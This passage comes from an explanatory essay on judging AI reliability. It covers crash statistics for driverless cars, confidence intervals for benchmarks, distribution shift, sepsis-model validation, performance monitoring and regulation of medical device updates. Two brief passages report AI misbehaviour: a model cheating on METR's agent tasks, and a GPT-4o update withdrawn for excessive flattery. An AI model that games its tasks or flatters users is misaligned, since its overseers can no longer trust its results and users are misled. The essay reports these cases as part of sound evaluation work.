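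*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such billion-mile estimates, including ones from Mobileye and Volvo, rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This is a problem for a fleet that has had one or two deaths, though it has little effect on the two larger figures for deaths in the table, which assume nearly 100. Under an exact calculation, the distance needed to match the human rate rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to 435 million with one and about 1.56 billion with ten.

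### The driverless record so far

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. That is almost exactly the distance in the zero-death calculation, which doesn't apply here because at least one crash involving a Waymo car was fatal. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a collision in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. If that were the only death in all 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate for 2013, and any further death would raise it. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to give separate figures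 for fatal crashes.

Injuries are common enough to measure. Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 such crashes where 58 were expected. A count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, Waymo reports 841 fewer, an 82% reduction. This implies about 185 crashes where 1,026 were expected, and these larger counts narrow the range to between 79% and 85%.

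These ranges cover chance variation in Waymo's own count but not the uncertainty in the human benchmark, which is also an estimate. Waymo makes a 32% correction for injury crashes not reported to the police, according to Clubic. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be more than 70%. Other differences are harder to quantify. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison leaves out motorways, covers cities with almost no snow and can't adjust for the time of day.

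An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, supports the same conclusion. It examined 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. But in Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had driven only 21 million miles there even by mid-2026, so a difference that small could easily be chance, but the overall average doesn't guarantee a similar result in any single city.

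Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing Waymo with average drivers, who include distracted people in old cars. Part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking, which a new car with a human driver can also have. This is a good objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person, but a weaker one to the claim that replacing average trips with Waymo trips would reduce injuries. The evidence for fewer injuries is strong on the kinds of streets where Waymo has driven. For deaths, the fleet has barely driven far enough for a perfect record to have shown a reduction.

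### Error bars for benchmarks

Benchmark scores for language models come from samples too, but developers often publish them without any error bar. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from all the questions that might have been in it. A score $p$ on $n$ independent questions then has a *standard error*, the typical size of its chance variation, of

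$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For the clinic's accuracy of 92% on 300 scans, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points and the interval runs from 89% to 95%.

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised benchmarks are too small to rely on the theorem. They simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Resampling the same questions with the bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow. The theorem's formula fails completely when a model gets every question right, because it gives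 a standard error of zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a flat prior or the *Wilson interval*, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100%. The clinic's 30 diseased scans show the difference:

| Misses in 30 scans | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% |
| 1 | −3.1% to 9.8% | 0.6% to 16.7% |
| 3 | −0.7% to 20.7% | 3.5% to 25.6% |

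With no misses, the Wilson limit is higher than the earlier 9.5% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

### Questions that come in groups

Neither formula helps if the questions aren't independent, which was also the problem with the brain recordings. Reading tests, for example, often include several questions about one passage. Miller corrects for this with *clustered* standard errors, which account for how much results within a group vary together. On DROP, a reading benchmark, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one.

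If a test has $m$ questions from each source, and results from the same source have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that software generates from templates by changing details such as the numbers. The correlation within a template was 0.74. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the factor is 7.7, so the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. In repeated draws, the standard deviation of the score was 9.2 points for the ten-template test and 2.7 points when all 100 problems came from different templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide for both tests, but for the ten-template test it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

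Clustered standard errors don't fully solve this when there are few groups. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%. In a test of 40 programming tasks from one software project, resampling whole projects gave zero coverage, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models usually find the same questions hard, so a developer can cancel much of the noise by comparing them question by question. In Miller's example, where the scores of the two models have a correlation of 0.5, this *paired* comparison reduces the variance by a third. To detect a difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time, a developer would still need

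$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 1/9}{0.03^2} \approx 969$$

independent questions, where 1/9 is the variance of the difference on a single question. Many specialised benchmarks have only a few hundred.

Suppose the clinic's new model gets 282 of the 300 test scans right and the old one gets 276. If the clinic ignores the pairing, the 95% interval for the two-point difference is about −2 to 6 points. The models disagree on only eight scans, and the new one is right on seven of them. Accounting for the pairing removes noise and narrows the interval to 0.2 to 3.8 points. This interval excludes zero, but it relies on a normal approximation that is unreliable with only eight disagreements, so the clinic needs a method suited to small counts. If each model were equally likely to be right on each of the eight scans, a split of 7–1 or more extreme in either direction would occur 7% of the time,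 so the result doesn't meet the usual 5% standard.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR gives models tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to their successes and failures.

For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, METR's 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the upper end was more than six times the lower. Only five of the test's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and these provide most of the direct evidence about long tasks. Even if a model completed all five, the zero-failure bound would allow a failure rate as high as 45% on tasks like them. Adding several hundred short tasks would narrow the interval very little, because they provide little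 evidence about how a model performs on long ones.

METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as failures treats the model as unable to do the tasks honestly, which may be false, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. A sampling interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it estimates only how much the result would change with different tasks under one scoring rule. Readers therefore need both estimates and an account of what the model did.

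### Earlier evidence and shorter tests

The zero-failure bound does not account for what people knew before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock, objects to this. It argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without extensive precautions, so the realistic question is how much the test driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

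Bayes' rule can answer that question. Suppose earlier evidence makes the clinic 90% sure that its model misses at most 1% of diseased scans, and the clinic needs to show that it misses at most 5%. A cautious method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, assumes the worst about whatever the earlier evidence leaves open. The worst case here is a 90% chance that the miss rate is exactly 1% and a 10% chance that it is just above 5%. After $n$ diseased scans without a miss, the probability that the model breaks the 5% limit is

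$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95^n}{0.1 \times 0.95^n + 0.9 \times 0.99^n}.$$

This falls below 5% after 19 scans, whereas the ordinary bound requires 59. If the clinic is only 50% sure beforehand, it needs 72, so weak evidence combined with cautious assumptions saves no scans. The comparison is rough, because the Bayesian 95% is a probability about this model, while the ordinary bound's 95% is the method's success rate.

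The shorter test is justified only if there is good reason to believe the 90%. Suppose another hospital reports that the same model found the disease in 100 out of 100 diseased scans. Adding those to the clinic's 30 would lower the bound on the miss rate from 9.5% to 2.3%. But if the other hospital's patients had more advanced disease, which is easier to see, the 2.3% bound would be wrong for the clinic. If the developer has retrained the model since, the 100 scans tested a different model. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors for a similar reason. They accept that an informative prior can give tighter intervals, but the information needed to choose a good one is usually missing or unreliable.

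Earlier results are safer for predicting how noisy a test will be, because the system's own answers still determine its score. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu used the public results of ten earlier systems to predict how much other systems' scores would vary if a test drew on fewer projects. For a typical system, the prediction was within 3% for tests that drew on at least two projects. On the mathematics problems, using the correlation from a pilot test to widen the intervals brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for single attempts.

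Most of the confidence that a system avoids very rare failures has to come from outside the test. Critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion uses, according to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Under the zero-failure rule, showing this would take 3 billion uses without a failure. Engineers of conventional systems rely instead on a near-complete understanding of how the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for learned models, so they prefer safeguards that don't depend on trusting the model. Their argument is weaker for the clinic, because a test can feasibly check its 5% limit. The clinic could reasonably count earlier evidence about the same model and similar patients if it chose the prior before seeing the results and also published the bound from its own scans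 alone.

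## Whether performance lasts after deployment

Even a large test covers only one version of a model and the patients who came during the test. A year later, the clinic may have different patients or a new scanner while the model is unchanged, or the developer may have changed the model while the patients are the same. If performance drops because the patients or equipment changed, the clinic probably needs a newer model, but if an update caused the drop, it needs the old version back.

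### Three ways the data can change

Let $x$ be a scan and $y$ the correct answer. The standard types of distribution shift differ in which probability changes:

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Covariate shift* | How common each kind of input is, $p(x)$ | The chance of disease given the scan, $p(y \mid x)$ | Patients over 70 rise from 20% to 40% of the total |
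| *Label shift* | How common each answer is, $p(y)$ | What diseased and healthy scans look like, $p(x \mid y)$ | The clinic starts screening people without symptoms, and the share with disease falls from 10% to 2% |
| *Concept drift* | The chance of disease given the scan, $p(y \mid x)$ | Possibly the scans themselves | Doctors adopt a wider definition of the disease, so some scans they used to label healthy now count as diseased |

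Real changes often mix these types. If a new scanner's images are brighter but the signs of disease look the same, the change is close to covariate shift. If a texture that indicated disease on the old scanner now also appears in healthy tissue, the correct answer for the same image has changed, which is concept drift.

### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how prediction error changes with a model's age, meaning the time since its training. They used 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and chose only data without sudden jumps. They paired each dataset with four common kinds of model, which made 128 pairs. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date $t_0$ and tested it on data from $dT$ days later. Their measure was the relative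 error

$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0 + dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)},$$

where MSE is the average squared error. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training.

Performance declined with age in 91% of the pairs. Some models got worse gradually, while others predicted well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one weather dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year, but a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate for several years. In other cases the typical error barely rose, but the gap between the best and worst predictions widened.

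Vela and colleagues go too far in concluding that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. A fixed model has the same expected error on any date if the cases keep coming from the same distribution, so the relationship between inputs and answers, or the mix of inputs, must have changed even where a plot of the answers looked steady. With share prices, the error may have grown simply because a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, none of which can predict a price above the highest one in its training data.

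The experiment shows that the same change can ruin one model and leave another unharmed, so a developer can't predict how long a model will stay useful from the data alone. The 91% figure applies to numerical predictions from tables, not to image classifiers or language models.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A model can also perform badly from its first day in a new place, which is easy to mistake for a decline over time. Hundreds of US hospitals have used a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of health-record software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built the first version from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan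 Medicine patients*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63. It triggered alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

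These figures don't show a decline over time, because the study didn't compare earlier patients with later ones. It tested the model at a different hospital and with a different definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests at other hospitals with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

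Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The third column of the table gives the risk score, out of 100, at which each system would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

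| Health system | AUROC | Score for 60% recall | Patients with sepsis | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

The first version's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The results leave out 10% to 30% of each site's sepsis cases, mainly patients who met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available.

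The new figures are good evidence that local fine-tuning and a better model can help when a system is moved to a new site. They are much weaker evidence about whether performance lasts, because data collection began as soon as each site installed the model, and the longest period, about 17 months, was summarised in a single AUROC.

### When the supplier changes the model

Users of a commercial language model may face a different problem, because the supplier can change the model even if they change nothing themselves. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% in March to 2% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime", so the update had changed the model's default answer rather than its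 mathematical ability. Users whose software relied on the old answers would still have had to deal with the change.

Suppliers can miss such changes in their own tests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering, despite good results on the company's standard tests. That September, Anthropic reported that faults in the software running its Claude models had degraded some answers for weeks, and that its routine evaluations hadn't caught the problem. Those answers got worse even though neither the inputs nor the models' parameters had changed.

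A model can also lose a useful ability while its benchmark scores improve. Schmidt Sciences' *When AI Leaves the Lab, What Can We Trust?* describes work by the computer scientist Aditi Raghunathan in which a language model with improving scores became less likely to use new information in its prompt. If a clinic pasted a revised dosing table into the prompt, such a model might still give the old dose. Raghunathan proposes repeatedly testing the model with prompts that contradict what it learned in training, and treating a steady fall in how often it follows them as an early warning.

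The clinic can separate the two causes by running a fixed set of messages with known answers through the service every week. Since the messages never change, a clear change in the results must come from the service. The clinic should not rely on another language model to grade the results, though, because the supplier may update that model too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that methods for separating a change in the grader from a change in the system still rest mainly on preprints.

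### Thirteen weeks to notice a decline

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its answers with confirmed outcomes. Suppose the clinic's model has an accuracy of 90%, and a change reduces it to 85%. The clinic wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of outcomes it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.10} + 0.842\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.90 - 0.85}\right)^2 \approx 252.$$

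The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve for the 5% and the 80%. With 20 confirmed outcomes a week, the clinic waits about 13 weeks. At 100 scans a week, the model makes about 65 extra errors in that time.

| Fall in accuracy | Outcomes needed | Weeks at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 4 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 13 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,471 | 74 |

A fall in recall, the share of ill patients the model identifies, takes longer to detect. If one patient in ten is ill, only two of the 20 weekly outcomes count towards recall, so the same test takes 35 weeks to detect a fall from 90% to 80%.

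The calculation also treats the original 90% as exact. If that figure came from a test on 300 scans, part of any apparent fall could be due to chance in the earlier test. Allowing for this raises the number of outcomes needed to about 1,200, which would take more than a year to collect.

In practice, the clinic would check the results every week, and a 5% false-alarm rate at each check would soon produce false alarms. A *cumulative sum* chart handles this by keeping a running total. Each error adds $\ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.41$, each correct answer subtracts 0.06, and the total never goes below zero. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 3, a standard approximation gives one false alarm every year and a half to two years, and an average delay of about nine weeks in detecting the fall in accuracy to 85%. The chart can also react quickly to a sudden, severe drop, since eight errors in a row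 set off the alarm.

All of this assumes that the outcomes are trustworthy. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the treatment prevents sepsis, the records show a false alarm. A model that works well can then appear to be getting worse.

### Monitoring without labels

Inputs arrive with every patient, so developers can detect a change in them much sooner. If the share of patients over 70 rises from 20% to 40%, 100 scans are usually enough to notice, because the share in a batch that size would normally vary by only about 4 percentage points. Developers can compare single measurements in this way, or train a classifier to distinguish old scans from new ones.

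The effect of the change on accuracy depends on how well the model performs in each age group. If it is right on 92% of scans in both groups, its accuracy stays the same. If it is right on 95% of younger patients' scans and 80% of older patients', its overall accuracy falls from 92% to 89%. The monitor raises the same alarm in both cases. Under pure covariate shift, the clinic can find out which case it faces by reweighting its old labelled scans to match the new age mix. Under concept drift, the correct answers change but the scans may look exactly as before, in which case a monitor of inputs raises no alarm.

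In 2024, Kore and colleagues reported a real example of a data shift that did not harm performance. Methods that compare chest X-rays detected the arrival of COVID-19, but the X-ray classifier in the study performed about as well as before. Vela and colleagues also reported hospital and weather models whose errors hardly changed for years while the data drifted.

Subasri and colleagues (2025) tested a way to monitor a model without labels, using the records of about 143,000 hospital patients in Toronto. They found that some shifts were harmful, including shifts between types of hospital and changes in laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor detected drift improved its predictions during the pandemic. Because the study replayed past data, it doesn't show how well a hospital would respond to alarms as they arrived.

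Some methods estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled cases. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that any such method depends on an assumption about how the data have changed, because without labels nobody can rule out that the correct answers have changed while the inputs have not. An alarm that the inputs have changed is therefore best used as a reason to collect labels quickly, such as by having a radiologist read 70 recent scans in one week instead of waiting for outcomes that arrive 20 at a time.

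### When the confidence scores decay too

Average confidence estimates accuracy only if the model stays calibrated, and the same changes that reduce accuracy can destroy calibration. Calibration can even fail while accuracy improves. Suppose the model is right on 95% of healthy patients and 70% of ill ones. When screening reduces the share of ill patients from 10% to 2%, its accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94.5%. But by Bayes' rule, the odds of disease behind every score shrink by the same factor:

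$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{0.02/0.98}{0.10/0.90}.$$

A patient with a risk score of 50% now has an actual risk of about 16%. The order of the patients is unchanged, so the AUROC does not reveal the error. In 2017, Davis and colleagues described a similar pattern in models that predict kidney injury at US veterans' hospitals. Over nine years, the models ranked patients about as well as before but increasingly overestimated their risk.

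This kind of error is easy to correct once the clinic knows the new disease rate. Concept drift is more dangerous. Suppose a new scanner leaves the two-level model's scores unchanged but raises its errors from 5 to 20 on the 250 scans it answers. The model still refers the other 50, and its reported confidence in its answers is still 98%, but only 92% of them are right. With the same penalties as before, the total loss rises from 10 to 25.

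Prediction intervals fail in the same way. If a model's errors follow a bell curve and their standard deviation grows by half, a 95% interval set at deployment contains the true value only 81% of the time. This could happen in the ageing models whose errors spread out. Adaptive conformal methods would widen the intervals, but only as fast as outcomes arrive. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, image classifiers became less accurate and less calibrated as the images became more corrupted. A clinic that relies on low confidence to catch errors should therefore monitor the calibration of the confidence scores as well as the accuracy of the answers.

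### Retraining on few recent cases

The clinic could retrain the network after a decline, but it has many old cases and few new ones. Vela and colleagues describe the difficulty as choosing training data that are both recent enough and large enough. Estimating the disease rate, which is much simpler than training a network, shows that old data remain useful for longer when the change is smaller. The old estimate of 10% comes from 300 patients. If the true rate is now 15%, an estimate from new patients alone has a smaller expected squared error than the old one after about 46 patients, or less than three weeks. If the rate has risen only to 12%, this takes about 150 patients, or eight weeks.

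The clinic also needs labelled scans to test the new model. After 13 weeks with the new scanner, it has 260, about 26 of them diseased. If it uses half for training, about 13 diseased scans are left for testing. Even if the model catches all of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 21%.

Continuing to train the existing network on new scans takes fewer examples than starting again, but it can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. The training loss counts only errors on the new scans, so nothing stops training from changing parameters the network needs for the old ones. If a second branch still uses the old scanner, its patients may get worse predictions after an update that looks like an improvement on the new scans.

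The simplest protection is *replay*, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data. Where privacy rules prevent the clinic from keeping old scans, it can penalise changes to important parameters instead. *Elastic weight consolidation*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

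where $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old predictions depend on parameter $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the developer values the old task. A high $\lambda$ preserves the old skill at the cost of learning less of the new one.

Forgetting is still a serious problem in language models. Jessy Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that teaching a model new facts by ordinary fine-tuning cut its score on an older set of questions by 89%. Training only a small set of added parameters cut the score by 71%. Their method, which updates only the parts of a special memory layer most specific to the new facts, cut it by 11%, but most models lack such a layer. In the same year, Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on example answers when both taught the new task equally well.

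### Networks that stop learning

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn new tasks, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Dohare and colleagues trained one network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture. They tested it on each task right after it had learned that task, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. Over many updates, some units stop responding to any input and others come to duplicate each other, which leaves less capacity for new patterns.

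Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, repeatedly resets a few little-used units to new random values. This kept the network able to learn throughout the series. Penalising large parameters also helped.

The clinic can avoid the problem more simply by retraining its network from scratch on all its data each time, because the network is small. A developer of a large language model can fine-tune each new version from the same saved original, so the effects of many small updates don't build up. Loss of plasticity matters most for systems that must keep learning for years without a restart. A medical device updated yearly would go through far fewer updates than the 2,000 successive tasks. Still, Raghunathan thinks developers don't yet have a very good way of updating large models.

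### Approving updates in advance

An updated medical model also has to be judged safe before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a manufacturer makes a significant change to an authorised device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), this system is based on the assumption that a device will stay largely the same while in use. Manufacturers therefore generally lock their models after authorisation, as *AEGIS* notes, so the parameters can't be adjusted when the patient population changes.

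A *predetermined change control plan* lets FDA review certain updates before the manufacturer makes them. FDA proposed the idea in 2019, Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the current guidance dates from August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and releasing them
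- an assessment of their impact

For example, a plan for a scan model could allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version matches the old one's recall on a locked test set. If an update follows the authorised plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that the plan doesn't allow the model to keep learning on its own or the manufacturer to replace it freely.

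*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, under such a plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. The developers also had to confirm that it was no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. This check could easily miss a five-point fall in sensitivity if a subgroup is small. With 60 diseased patients and a sensitivity of 90%, the standard error is almost 4 percentage points.

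Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%), according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among 168 devices from 2024 (17%), so the share depends heavily on the year and on which devices researchers include. Dabek and colleagues consider the low use a missed opportunity and say the barriers to wider use remain unidentified. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, but it doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give (*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*).

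A plan for updates doesn't ensure that anyone notices when one is needed. *AEGIS* explains that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. In September 2025, FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Congress has also told the agency to assess whether it needs new legal powers for this.

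It is harder to establish whether performance lasts when a device uses generative AI. By June 2026, FDA appeared not to have authorised any such device. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that covers monitoring after release, and comments are open until 19 October. Manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying language model as well as their own product (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026).

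That exchange is reasonable only where outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. A manufacturer that pooled outcomes from 50 clinics like this one would get 1,000 a week, enough to detect a five-point fall in accuracy within days if it affected every clinic. If the fall affected only one clinic, pooled accuracy would drop by just a tenth of a percentage point, and that clinic would still need 13 weeks of its own outcomes to detect it.

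## When reliance in high-stakes use is justified

The clinic can't stop treating patients for the 13 weeks it may take to notice a decline in its model, so it has to act on the model's answers while the evidence is incomplete. *Justified reliance* is reliance in proportion to the evidence. The more harm a wrong answer could do before someone corrects it, the better the clinic's reasons must be for thinking that wrong answers are rare. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar standard in engineering called *assurance*, which means supporting a claim, such as "this system will fail at most once in a million uses", well enough that believing it is rational.

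The same test result can justify one degree of reliance on a model but not another. If the model finds the disease in all 30 diseased test scans, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%. That is good enough for a second opinion on scans that a radiologist has already read, but not for letting the model clear patients alone if the clinic's limit is a 5% miss rate.

Users' trust in a model can change without any change in the evidence. A doctor may trust a model more because its reports are well written, or stop trusting it after one memorable mistake. If the model had an error rate of 8% in tests, one error in a hundred answers is weak evidence that it is more accurate than it was in tests, so the error is no reason to trust it less.

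### The argument

The case for asking all three questions about a model (whether it signals its errors, whether its performance lasts and whether it rests on enough evidence) has four premises:

1. The cases in which an error does the most harm are often rare in the data.
2. Conditions change after deployment, and confirmed outcomes arrive slowly.
3. A deployed system will therefore meet cases on which its users have little evidence about its performance.
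4. Relying on the system in those cases is justified only if there is good reason to think it generalises to them, or if it signals doubt and someone acts on the signal.

High-stakes use needs sound learning from little data, honest reporting of uncertainty, and continued checking. Sound learning makes the model more likely to generalise to rare cases. Uncertainty must be reported for cases where nobody knows whether the model will generalise. Checking must continue because a change in patients or software can make both what the model learned and its reported uncertainty unreliable.

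The argument doesn't claim that these properties are sufficient. A well-calibrated model that someone uses for the wrong purpose can still do harm.

### Rare cases and large pretrained models

Suppose one scan in a thousand shows a rare form of a disease, and missing it does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. A model that always misses the rare form and is wrong on 8% of other scans makes about 80 ordinary errors and one rare error per thousand scans. That one error causes about 56% of the total harm, yet learning to recognise the rare form perfectly would raise the model's accuracy only from 91.9% to 92.0%.

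Such cases seem less likely to be rare in the data when a model has been pretrained on a large dataset. A network that another team trained on millions of scans may have learned from hundreds of examples of the rare form. The weather model forecast category 5 storms in one ocean basin after training on strong storms elsewhere, which shows that this kind of transfer can work.

The objection is right about learning, but testing remains almost as hard. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses at most 5% of patients with the rare form, the clinic needs to test it on 59 such patients with no misses. At 100 scans a week, finding that many would take more than 11 years. A pretrained model may have a much lower miss rate, but the clinic can't demonstrate this any sooner. Fifty clinics of the same size could collect the cases in about 12 weeks if they pooled their data, confirmed every diagnosis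 and the model behaved the same way on all their scanners. Published collections of rare cases are a quicker source, but a pretrained model may have already learned from those cases.

### Starting small and extending

Conditions are stable in some uses, such as analysing an archive of old scans, and outcomes are known quickly in others, such as weather forecasting. In the clinic, conditions change and outcomes take time to appear, so clinicians must decide how far a good past record supports relying on a system in the future.

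Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb. If a system has run for $n$ hours without a failure and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without one is about 50%. The rule follows from Bayes' rule if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand:

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } m \text{ hours}) = \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

A year without a failure therefore gives only a 50% chance of another such year, but a 91% chance of five more weeks.

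Engineers who are already confident in a design can justify longer use from the same failure-free record. If they are 95% confident that a system has no faults, then after $n$ hours without a failure they can expect about $10n$ more, according to Bloomfield and Rushby's conservative Bayesian calculation. They can then extend the system's use in steps, a method called *bootstrapping*. An aircraft system may need assurance for a billion hours over the lifetime of its fleet, but perhaps only 100,000 in the first year, when few copies are flying. Engineers can support that first year with 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, and the year's record then helps to justify the second.

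The clinic could copy the method by letting the model clear a few patients at first and more as the record grows. But it would lack the engineers' initial confidence, which depends on understanding the design. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, in part because it exposes early users to more risk. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, so a new scanner or a model update would weaken the evidence from the clinic's record. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* likewise acknowledges that evidence sufficient for one generation of language models may not be sufficient for the next.

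### When a good average is enough

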